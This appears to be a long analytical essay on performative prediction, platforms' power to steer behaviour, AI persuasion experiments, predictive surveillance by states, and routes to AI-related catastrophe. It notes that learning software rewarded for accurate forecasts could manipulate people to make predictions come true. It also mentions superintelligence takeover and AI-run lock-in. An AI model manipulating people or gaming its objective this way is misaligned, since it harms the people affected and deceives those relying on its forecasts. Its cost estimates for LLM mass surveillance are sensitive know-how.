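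*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast changes the economy. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed this was too pessimistic. If the outcome depends continuously on the prediction, and both lie between 0 and 1, then at least one prediction comes true even after everyone has reacted to it.

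That sounds reassuring, but a forecast can come true for bad reasons. Take borrowers who have a 5% chance of defaulting at the bank's lowest interest rate. The bank charges more when it predicts a higher risk p, and the higher charge makes default more likely:

actual risk = 0.05 + 0.5 × p

The bank first predicts that 5% of these borrowers will default, charges interest accordingly, and sees 7.5% default. It retrains its model and predicts 7.5%, after which 8.75% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates settle at 10%, because 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. The forecast is now right, but half of the defaults happen only because of the extra interest. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a model *performatively stable* and compare it to an echo chamber, since the data collected after the bank starts using it match its predictions.

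The bank could discover the problem by lending to a random sample of these borrowers at its lowest rate, and an employer could hire a few of the people its software rejects. Without such a trial, the evidence is one-sided. Fybish and Susnjak note that a lender's later data may cover only the loans it approved, so they cannot show which refusals were mistakes. Likewise, when a judge jails a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody can see what the defendant would have done if released.

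According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction*, Véliz argues in *Prophecy* that forecasts can obscure who is accountable for a decision. An official who refuses someone parole can point to a risk score, and it may seem that nobody chose the outcome. In the podcast, Véliz adds that people who accept a prophet's account of the future give up some of their ability to choose a different one. This seems right when people believe the forecast and see no alternative. But even a forecast that everyone believes can fail because of how people respond to it, as when drivers hear that a road will be clear and crowd onto it.

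### A measure of how far a firm can move people

*Performative power* is a measure of how far an organisation can change a population's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as the largest average change that any algorithm available to the firm would cause:

P = max over f of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here N is the number of people, z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what that person would do if the firm switched to algorithm f. The investigator chooses dist, a measure of how far apart the two behaviours are. E is the average over chance, and the sum is over all N people.

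Suppose a video site has four viewers, who watch 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes of political video a day. Under algorithm A they would watch 16, 14, 36 and 34 minutes, a change of 6 minutes each. Total viewing would stay at 100 minutes, so someone who looked only at the total would see no change. Under algorithm B they would watch 11, 12, 28 and 28 minutes, changes of 1, 8, 2 and 12 minutes, which average 5.75. If the site has no other options, its performative power is 6 minutes, the larger of the two averages. If it can pick an algorithm separately for each viewer, it can cause changes of 6, 8, 6 and 12 minutes, which raises its performative power to an average of 8 minutes.

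The result depends on which people, behaviour and algorithms the investigator considers. A site could have a lot of power over what people watch and almost none over how they vote. Hardt and colleagues also stress that power makes harm possible but not certain. A navigation app that can redirect a million drivers might use its power to prevent traffic jams.

The same framework separates two ways for a firm to become better at prediction. Let φ be the firm's old model and θ its new one. D(φ) is how people behave under the old model, D(θ) is how they would behave under the new one, and Risk is the average error. Then:

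Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The equation is true by definition, but its two parts correspond to different activities. A firm reduces the first term by *learning*, which means fitting its model more closely to what people already do, and the term in brackets by *steering*, which means changing what they do. For example, a news site might predict which of two stories each reader will open, using a model that is wrong for 30% of readers on past data. If the site then puts the predicted story at the top of the page, more readers open it, and the error might fall to 10%, which is 0.30 + (0.10 − 0.30), without the site learning anything more about its readers.

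Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power cannot gain much from steering people's behaviour. Under their assumptions, the best possible model's loss is at most 4LP lower than that of a model that only learns to predict behaviour, where P is the firm's performative power and L measures how sharply its loss responds to changes in behaviour. When P is zero, the firm cannot change how people behave, much as a small farmer cannot change the market price of wheat.

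"Performative Power" analyses competition using a simplified market in which people change their behaviour to get a favourable prediction. Suppose a high ranking on a site is worth $500 a month to a video maker who could earn $400 on another site. She will spend at most $100 a month adapting her videos to the first site's algorithm. If the other site closes and she has no alternative, she will spend up to $500. A monopoly therefore has the most performative power, and alternatives reduce it. Personalisation increases it because the firm can push each person to her own limit instead of setting one standard for everyone.

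In this model, performative power falls to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes, because people go to whichever firm demands less of them. This result is fragile, since few people would leave a social network for a slightly better one if their friends stayed behind. Hardt and colleagues also point out that colluding firms regain the power of a monopoly. Employers who all rent the same hiring score might have a similar effect without colluding.

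### What happens when a search engine reorders its results

Measuring performative power on a real platform is difficult for outsiders. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out that when platforms run the experiments, they keep the ability to experiment to themselves, while independent researchers see less and may come into conflict with the platforms' rules. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt avoided relying on the platforms by having 85 volunteers install a browser extension. From September 2023 to January 2024, the extension randomly rearranged the volunteers' Google and Bing results before the page appeared. The researchers recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

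Google's top ordinary result normally got 43% of the clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24%. This gives a lower bound of 0.19 on Google's performative power over clicks on the top result. Moving the result down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On searches that brought up a shopping box, a lower position combined with ads and boxes reduced its clicks by 66%, although these searches made up only about 3% of the data. In an initial trial, users showed no sign of noticing the changes.

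Other evidence supports this. *Market or Markets?* (2024) describes a natural experiment by Benjamin Edelman and Zhenyu Lai, who compared similar searches with and without Google's flight-booking box. The box raised paid clicks to travel agencies by 65% and cut unpaid clicks by 55%. For search advertising, Hardt and colleagues use an older estimate that moving an ad from the second slot to the first adds 0.0048 clicks each time it appears, an increase of 21% over the second slot's usual clicks.

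To estimate a search engine's power over a business from such figures, an investigator also has to know how much of the business's traffic comes through the search engine. In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner that uses partly assumed numbers, Google supplies 80% of the visits to a shopping site, the site is in the top two results for 70% of those, and reordering removes about 53% of the clicks (80% of the 66% above, to be cautious). Multiplying these three percentages shows that Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic.

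The 85 volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted personally, so they may not be typical, but the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for British users. A more important limitation is that opening a different link is a small change in behaviour, and someone looking for a toaster may not care much which shop sells it. The extension used no information about the volunteers, so its power to redirect their clicks came from control over the page. Google's predictions matter indirectly, because people trust the first result when it is usually a good one.

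Control over what people see seems to have much less effect on their political opinions, at least over a few months. Before the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. After three months, these users were spending much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and level of polarisation had not measurably changed. The experiment could not test the effect of many years of use, or of changing everybody's feed at once.

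### Changing people to fit the prediction

A company that sells predictions could make them look more accurate than they are by steering people's behaviour towards them. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a ride-hailing platform that wants to sell risk scores to an insurer. The platform predicts how much each driver in a trial group will use its app while driving a week later. In the meantime, it sends more notifications to drivers who are using the app less than predicted and fewer to those who are using it more. The insurer is then impressed by how closely the predictions match what the drivers did.

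Without interference, the expected squared error for a driver has three parts:

error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the driver's own unpredictability. Bias is the driver's true average minus the model's average prediction, and variance is how much the prediction would differ if the platform had trained the model on other data. When the platform interferes, the formula becomes:

error = new noise + (effect + bias)² + variance

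where "effect" is the average change in behaviour that the platform causes. Suppose a driver normally uses the app for 20 minutes a day, but the model predicts 30, so the bias is −10. If the noise is 25 and the variance 4, the expected error is 25 + 100 + 4, or 129. The platform now sends enough notifications to add 10 minutes a day. If the noise stays the same, the error falls to 25 + 0 + 4, or 29. The platform has cut its error by 78% by making the driver more dangerous. If the model had predicted too little use, the same strategy would have made the driver safer.

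The insurer also loses, because the scores will be much less accurate for drivers whom the platform leaves alone. Shmueli and Tafti argue that the insurer's routine experiments would be unlikely to reveal the manipulation, because the affected drivers would be spread evenly between the groups it compares. Software that learns by trial and error could adopt the strategy without anyone planning it, if its developers rewarded accurate forecasts.

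The paper shows that the strategy is possible, but Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence that platforms use it. The motive is also weaker than it may appear. The law professor Frank Pasquale worried about a Facebook service that predicts customers' loyalty, because a company that has sold a forecast has a financial interest in making it true. But an advertiser who learns that a customer is about to leave usually wants to keep her. The advertiser is paying to change her behaviour, and would be unhappy to find that the platform had driven her away to make its forecast correct.

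### How much personal data add to persuasion

Political campaigns have long hoped to persuade more people by fitting the message to the voter, which is called microtargeting. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested this with adverts about American policy issues. They showed the adverts to a first group of people, then used machine learning to predict which advert would best persuade each kind of person. In their first study, targeted adverts moved attitudes at least 70% more on average than the untargeted strategies. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the study's two issues. They also found no evidence that using more than one fact about each person helped further, so a campaign that knew only a voter's party, for example, might get most of the benefit.

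In advertising, the best-known positive result comes from Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017), who used Facebook likes to match adverts to people's personalities. In one campaign, an advert for beauty products led to roughly 50% more purchases when it matched the viewer's level of extraversion. The campaign reached about 3.1 million people but led to only 390 purchases in total. Critics pointed out that Facebook's own software had decided who saw each advert, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

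Conversation gives software more chances to adapt. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the debaters basic facts about their opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human of moving its opponent towards its side when it had those facts, but no clear advantage when it didn't. This is probably the best evidence that a little personal data can make a large difference, but 900 people spread over several conditions is a small sample for measuring that difference.

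In a much larger test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group. The average shift was 9.4 points.

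The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. They told the model the participant's starting opinion and reasons, trained models on earlier conversations that came with this information, or had a second model use the information to select the most persuasive reply. The last two methods also used nine demographic and political facts. On average, personal data added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. By contrast, telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

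This is strong evidence against the idea that changing voters' minds depends mainly on having a secret file on each of them. However, the personal data in the experiment were answers to a questionnaire, and a company with years of someone's searches and messages might be able to do more. People also reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and even the models without personal data could adapt to this. The experiment therefore measures only what a file adds to a conversation, which is less than the total value of knowing about the person.

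*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Of the people who started out opposed to a position, 48% supported it straight after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and talking to canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by about 7p.

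None of these comparisons tested what personal data add. AI's advantage seems to come from volume, since it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had vanished after about four and a half months.

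### Zuboff and her critics

Zuboff argues that companies selling predictions have moved from watching people to changing them, because the surest way to predict behaviour is to control it. In a passage that Shmueli and Tafti quote, she writes that the companies' interventions "nudge, tune, herd, manipulate, and modify behavior in specific directions". Her examples include a phrase inserted into someone's Facebook feed, a "buy" button that appears at the right moment, and a car engine that shuts down when an insurance payment is late.

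The writer Cory Doctorow replied in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff believes too much of what the industry tells its customers. Advertising companies have an obvious reason to say their data let them change people's minds. He thinks the data mostly help sellers find people who were already interested, such as someone who has been searching for a new fridge, and that the companies' real power comes from monopoly.

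An experiment at eBay shows how easily advertisers can confuse finding customers with persuading them. Thomas Blake and colleagues (2015) had the company stop paying for adverts that appeared when people searched for its name. Nearly all the people who would have clicked on the adverts reached eBay through the unpaid results instead, so the adverts were an excellent predictor of who would visit the site but had caused almost none of the visits.

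In a 2019 review in *The Baffler*, the critic Evgeny Morozov objected that Zuboff treats behaviour modification as the driving purpose of these companies, when it may be just one of several ways they seek profit and dominance. If he is right, a company would drop behaviour modification as soon as something else paid better, and banning it would leave most of the company's power in place.

The persuasion experiments mostly support Doctorow, since an addition of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale is far from control over what people think. But his objection does not apply to power that comes from controlling something people need. The bank and the employer have this kind of power, and so does the insurer in Zuboff's car engine example, which involves no persuasion. The search experiment also shows that a company can change a large share of what people do on its own pages. Doctorow's emphasis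 on monopoly fits well with the results of Hardt and colleagues, in which a firm's power over people depends on how easily they can leave.

### Small effects on many people

Zuboff's defenders can also reply that an effect too small to notice in any one person can still matter across a population. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment on 61 million American Facebook users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Most saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who said they had voted. This reminder raised turnout by about 0.39 percentage points compared with no message. The researchers estimated that it produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through the friends of people who saw it. A reminder without the pictures had no detectable effect on turnout, so the effect seems to have depended on personal data, in this case a list of each user's friends.

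The arithmetic is similar for persuasion. In an election with 40 million voters and a margin of 200,000, a campaign can change the result by switching 100,000 votes. It could do this by reaching a tenth of voters and switching 2.5% of them. When margins are this narrow, how many people a campaign can reach may matter more than how persuasive it is with each of them, as Hackenburg and colleagues also argue.

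Reaching voters is the difficult part. The typical conversation in the later experiments lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Few voters would talk for that long without pay, and those who did might also hear from the other side. Attempts to influence people can also backfire. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) cites campaigns that pushed behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended, as well as small changes to platforms that had lasting effects on users. It concludes that the usual short-term experiments are not enough to capture how users and the system react to each other.

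These obstacles are smaller for a company that owns a popular platform or chatbot. Its users come back every day without being paid, and no rival can change the same page to push them the other way. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to persuasive AI, the companies supplying it could still decide which positions their models would argue for. Daily use might also renew an effect that would otherwise fade in a few months. The experiments so far do not test this, since they measure the effect that remains after one or a few conversations. People who talked to the same chatbot every day might become easier to persuade or more suspicious of it.

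## How power over a population could become a catastrophe

A state can do more with a forecast than a company can, because it also controls the police, the courts and the borders. The worst outcome that critics of predictive systems fear is *entrenched rule*, meaning rule that no election, revolt, defection or succession can end any longer. The argument for taking it seriously has three premises:

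1. Monitoring and prediction make organised opposition cheap to stop.
2. A regime with this protection does not fall.
3. Such rule spreads far enough and lasts long enough to count as a catastrophe.

An existential catastrophe requires all three, but a global catastrophe requires less, because a regime could kill many millions of people and then fall. Some governments have killed on a vast scale using records no more advanced than card indexes.

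### What states have already done with lists and scores

*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) collects cases in which governments used censuses and population registers against the people in them. In 1940, the Netherlands had an unusually complete register that included each resident's religion. The German occupiers and Dutch officials used it to find Jews. About 73% of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. In Rwanda in 1994, killers at roadblocks used identity cards that stated the holder's ethnicity to pick out Tutsi.

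The register cannot explain the whole difference between the Netherlands and its neighbours. The country had few places to hide, its civil servants mostly cooperated, and part of France was unoccupied until late 1942. But the register saved the killers much work, and it involved no forecasting. Dutch officials had recorded people's religion in peacetime for ordinary administrative reasons, and a different government then used the information.

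Police in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, use software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and sends officers the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained the officers' phone app and reverse-engineered it for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app flagged people who used a lot of electricity, avoided their own front door, rarely spoke to neighbours, or had any of 51 network tools on their phones, including WhatsApp. Many of the checks were simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to someone else.

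The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists later published leaked bulletins with figures for one week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Police sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and formally detained another 706, so about two-thirds lost their freedom, often for legal behaviour. The figures don't include how many had planned anything. *The Limits Of Control* (Cvrk, 2026), an opinion piece strongly hostile to the Chinese government, plausibly argues that the officials involved don't win promotion by clearing false alarms.

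The deadliest reported use of scoring is in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call, quoted six Israeli intelligence officers on a system called Lavender. By their account, it gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at one point it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The officers said a check on a sample had found the system about 90% accurate. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an air strike.

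The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system in question as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the list, so the figures remain uncertain.

Most scoring of residents in China is less drastic. The country has no single national score for its citizens, according to *Учёные предупредили, что ИИ может превратить социальный рейтинг Китая в систему слежки* (2026). The article describes a Stanford study of one city's scheme, in which adults started with 1,000 points and gained or lost them under 389 rules. Petitioning the authorities could affect a person's score, and people in the lowest band could come under police observation. The scheme scored past behaviour,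 but Lin Jianxing, a Chinese researcher, warns in the same article that AI could lead officials to restrict people for what they might do.

### Stopping opposition while it is small

Many movements depend on a few people willing to go first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100. One person will riot whatever the others do, one will join if one other person is rioting, one needs two others, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. But if the person who needed one companion needed two instead, the first person would riot alone. Police who could find and remove the right one or two people could therefore prevent a huge protest with very little effort. This would be difficult because the two crowds look nearly identical beforehand.

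Until recently, watching everyone was also expensive, because people had to read what the state collected. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 residents, as well as some 189,000 informers. At the same ratio, China would need nearly eight million full-time staff. Computers could help collect data long before they could help much with understanding it. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, writes that America's National Security Agency spent billions of dollars on mass collection, and that the only result it could show was finding one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group.

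Language models remove most of the cost of reading people's messages. Suppose that each of China's 1.4 billion people sends and receives 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, equivalent to about 2,200 English words. That is about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a year. At 10 cents per million tokens, roughly what small models cost in 2025, processing a year's text once would cost about $150 million, or 11 cents per person. Phone calls and video would cost much more.

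Ball imagines how an American government might use such tools against protests over immigration raids. AI agents posing as local residents join the protesters' private chat groups. Software matches usernames to real names, cameras alert police when particular people cross a line, and police make mass arrests. Ball argues that all this technology already exists. His scenario relies mostly on identifying people and reading their plans, which software does much better than forecasting what they will do.

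The best evidence that surveillance reduces unrest comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023). They compared almost three million Chinese government contracts with reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest, and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition software after unrest. People protest more in good weather, so the researchers tested whether the software worked by measuring how much good weather increased unrest in different places. The increase was smaller in places that had already bought more of the software. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, because local governments do not choose the weather. However, the counts of unrest come from news reports, which may miss censored protests, and facial recognition identifies people but does not predict what they will do.

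Cvrk mentions a case that shows how little forecasting a determined official may need. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings, and depositors planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. Officials turned the depositors' Covid health codes red, which kept them off public transport. The city's own inquiry found that officials had changed the codes of 1,317 people. They did not need a model to predict who might protest, because the names of the angry depositors were already on file. The tactic worked only briefly, and around a thousand depositors gathered in the city that July. The authorities soon began to repay some of the money.

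Chinese officials have wanted real forecasts for years. In 2017 the country's security chief briefed the top leadership on using AI to predict threats to social order, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Behind the Golden Shield*. Several more recent proposals, like the Fujian academy's patent, are about reacting faster. China Media Project describes a patent for software that would improve by reviewing recordings of any incident it had missed.

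About 100,000 documents have leaked from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. They show that in early 2024 Geedge and a state-backed laboratory called MESA Lab were building profiles of people from telecoms, social media and location data so that AI could pick out those who might pose a political risk, according to Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk*, a syndicated New York Times story. Chosun Online's *反逆者を識別…中国が「マイノリティーリポート」さながらの国家AI監視網を開発* (2026) lists behaviour that would raise a person's score, such as using VPNs often, reading foreign media, returning to protest sites and having contact with activists.

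*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Vanderbilt's Wicked Problems Lab, 2026), the main analysis of the leak, concludes that AI can now flag potential threats for suppression before dissent emerges. Digi24's *Big Brother-ul de la Beijing vrea să identifice viitorii disidenți* quotes the Vanderbilt researchers, in Romanian translation, as adding that the state would then act on what it believes a citizen will do, rather than on anything the citizen has done.

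Geedge may be a long way from achieving this. Chosun Online writes as though the scoring system already works, but Business Standard describes it as apparently still being researched. According to La Nación's *China apunta la IA a predecir quién podría representar un riesgo político*, American limits on chip exports slowed the project and forced Geedge to use older chips and weaker models. Adding intercepted calls or video would take still more computing power. The shortage may not last, since Washington has relaxed some of the limits and China is developing its own chips. None of these reports gives a figure for how often the forecasts were right.

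### Frightened people and bad data

Punishing people for their opinions gives them a reason to hide those opinions. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. This is a problem for rulers who rely on data, because a model trained on what frightened people write and do may learn only how they behave when they know the state is watching.

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a version of this problem with censorship software and real censored Chinese posts. The software was less accurate when its training data came from a more heavily censored and repressed population. Its performance fell most in a crisis, when people started to write what they really thought. Adding more of the same kind of data did not solve the problem, although data from freer countries helped. Forecasting what a writer will do is a different task from deciding whether to delete a post, but it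 depends at least as much on knowing what people believe.

A ruler's own officials may spoil the data too. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mei and Jake Rinaldi (2026) describe AI as a way for China's leaders to work around a security bureaucracy that they have not managed to unify. They warn that this could cause more false alarms, and that officials may manipulate the data. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI can also reinforce a ruler's mistakes. If he believes that a district is disloyal, he sends more police there, they record more offences, and a model trained on the records seems to confirm his belief. In a democracy, the press or an election might correct the mistake.

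Anastasopoulos and Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI can make repression cheaper and more precise in the short run, but argue that large-scale predictive control faces "a binding constraint". The evidence on frightened populations and on forecasting individual lives supports their argument if the aim is to predict who will rebel.

But a ruler may not need to know. Many rulers mainly want people to be too afraid to act, which requires much less accuracy. Suppose that taking part in a protest is worth V to someone and that punishment would cost them C. The state punishes a share g of those who protest and a share i of those who stay at home. A person who cares only about these things will stay at home if:

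V < (g − i) × C

A model as accurate as the best register model in the Dutch fertility challenge would be poor at finding protest organisers, because nearly everyone it flagged would be innocent. But if police made errors at the same rates when deciding whom to punish for protesting, a protester would have a 64% chance of being punished and someone who stayed at home a 9% chance. If the punishment were severe, that difference of 55 percentage points would be enough to keep most people at home.

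The formula also shows that deterrence fails when the score depends on things people cannot change, such as their ethnicity or having a brother in exile. Staying at home then does not make them any safer, so g and i are almost equal. The ruler pays for mass punishment and faces the resentment it causes without deterring them much. Imprisoning 9% of a country would be very expensive, though banning the same people from travelling would not be. Deterrence also depends on what people believe about the system, so a ruler who convinces everyone that the software is infallible can deter them even if it barely works.

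Deterrence makes the data problem worse, because an obedient population reveals even less about itself. The streets could stay quiet for years while the ruler has no idea how many people would join a revolt. His ignorance might end his rule, but it could also do enormous harm while he stays in power. Cvrk recalls that in 1958 and 1959 frightened Chinese officials reported harvests that did not exist. The government requisitioned grain on the basis of those reports, and tens of millions of people starved, but the Communist Party has remained in power.

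### Whether closely watched regimes fall

East Germany is the usual counterexample to the claim that surveillance makes a regime safe. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Stasi had reported at length on the discontent that year. But the Soviet Union was no longer willing to send troops to save the government, and on the night of the march the local leaders and police commanders decided not to use force. Better forecasts would not have solved either problem. In Bangladesh, student-led protests forced the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, to flee in August 2024, even though the country had a national centre for monitoring phone and internet traffic.

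Most dictators have more to fear from insiders than from crowds. Milan Svolik (2012) counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them (68%) in coups, popular uprisings removed 32, and public pressure to democratise removed another 30. A system that prevented every protest but no coups would have prevented only about a fifth of these removals. Surveillance can also help a ruler watch his generals, but whoever runs it would be well placed to organise a coup.

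Some evidence, however, suggests that surveillance lowers the risk of a revolt and may prolong a regime. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright (2020) found that dictatorships using more digital repression faced fewer protests. Those that survived from 2000 to 2017 had also used more of it, on average, than those that fell. It is hard to tell how much the repression contributed, because a rich and well-organised dictatorship can afford more technology and would probably last longer anyway. We also can't settle the question from past collapses, because none of the regimes that fell had software that could read everyone's messages. Nor does the evidence show that a regime with such surveillance is safe from its own members.

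Even a ruler who survives every plot will die, and the regime may change under his successor. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), argued that the Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian mainly because Stalin's and Mao's successors were less committed. A monitoring system might help a ruler choose a loyal successor, but the successor could still change his mind once in charge. Caplan also thought that the example of richer and freer countries weakened belief in the totalitarian system, which is one reason why global reach matters so much to the argument.

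### How long and how far

Suppose that a regime has the same chance h of falling each year. Its chance of surviving for T years is:

P(survival) = (1 − h)^T

A regime with a 2% risk of falling each year has a 13% chance of lasting a century. If surveillance cuts that risk to 0.2%, the chance rises to 82%, which would be terrible for anyone living there. The regime would last about ten times as long on average, but it still would not be permanent. Its chance of lasting a thousand years would be 14%, and its chance of lasting ten thousand years would be about two in a billion.

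A regime has a real chance of lasting forever only if its risk of falling keeps shrinking. Suppose the risk is 20% in the first century, 10% in the second, 5% in the third, and continues to halve. The chance that the regime never falls is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × ..., or about 65%. A government that learned from every failed plot might reduce its risk this way, but no government has lasted long enough to show whether this is possible.

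*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a more detailed case for permanence. It argues that AI systems able to do everything people can do could run a government's institutions, enforce its rules and keep exact copies of its founding aims. Succession would no longer be a problem, because these officials would never die or abandon those aims, and there might be no human soldiers left to refuse an order. This is probably the best answer to the examples of East Germany and Stalin's successors. But it depends on AI agents that reliably do what their rulers want, which requires far more than software that scores people, so prediction alone would not give a regime this kind of stability.

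Surveillance tools are spreading between countries, but it is just as uncertain whether control of this kind could become global. *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of China as the largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. Business Standard reports that Geedge has sold its network software to Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Myanmar and Pakistan. A separate study by Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies are particularly likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. Weber warns in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* that China's development of such technologies could strengthen its model of government and spread repression abroad.

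Democracies use these tools too. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* summarises an analysis of six surveillance, policing and propaganda systems from democracies and dictatorships. According to a 404 Media investigation quoted in Techdirt's *predictive policing*, US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers they do not suspect of any particular crime.

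However, countries that buy the same software remain separate regimes. Myanmar's military government, a Geedge customer, has faced an armed revolt across much of the country since 2021. Suppose the world consisted of 20 independent dictatorships, each with a 5% chance of falling in any decade. The chance that all of them survived would be 0.95^20, or 36%, over a decade and about one in 28,000 over a century. Real dictatorships would not be independent, since they could help one another, and another dictator might replace one who fell. Still, a worldwide system would need either a single government or an alliance that reliably put down revolts in every member country, and rulers have rarely trusted one another enough to form such an alliance.

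There is good evidence that monitoring makes opposition easier to stop, though more of it concerns identifying people than predicting what they will do. The evidence that this keeps regimes in power is mixed, and the idea that such a regime could become permanent or global is conjecture. A temporary catastrophe is easier to imagine. States using lists and scores have already detained and killed people on a large scale, and a powerful government could do much worse even if it didn't last forever.

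### Catastrophe through many smaller harms

Entrenched rule is one overwhelming outcome with one main cause. Some philosophers think AI is at least as likely to lead to disaster through many harms that are not existential on their own. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive risk*, in which one overwhelming event causes a catastrophe, from *accumulative risk*, in which many smaller harms build up and interact until something triggers a collapse. Its main example of a decisive event is a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence. Entrenched rule could develop more slowly than such a takeover, but it would also give one actor an overwhelming advantage.

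The accumulative process starts with separate disturbances, such as a faulty trading program or a wave of fake videos, which spread through economic, political and military systems that depend on one another. Some get worse as they spread, because one system's errors become another's inputs or because the response to a problem aggravates it. For example, governments that watch people more closely provoke resistance, which they answer with more surveillance. Each round leaves society less able to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

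Kasirzadeh illustrates the process with a scenario set in 2040. By then AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, and small laboratories can make dangerous pathogens. Surveillance is normal in democracies, people censor themselves, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Distrust of official information hampers the response, and failures in other AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

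One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, as the Covid pandemic demonstrated. But this only supports the claim that a crisis can become global. The pandemic reached almost every country, but the world economy recovered within a few years. To be existential, a collapse would also have to prevent survivors from rebuilding, and the scenario includes no reason why it would. Kasirzadeh accepts that the model needs testing with simulations.

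Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into three claims: that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these harms will be much worse together than apart, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions. Bales aims to show that this route to catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and so sets aside the ways AI could help.

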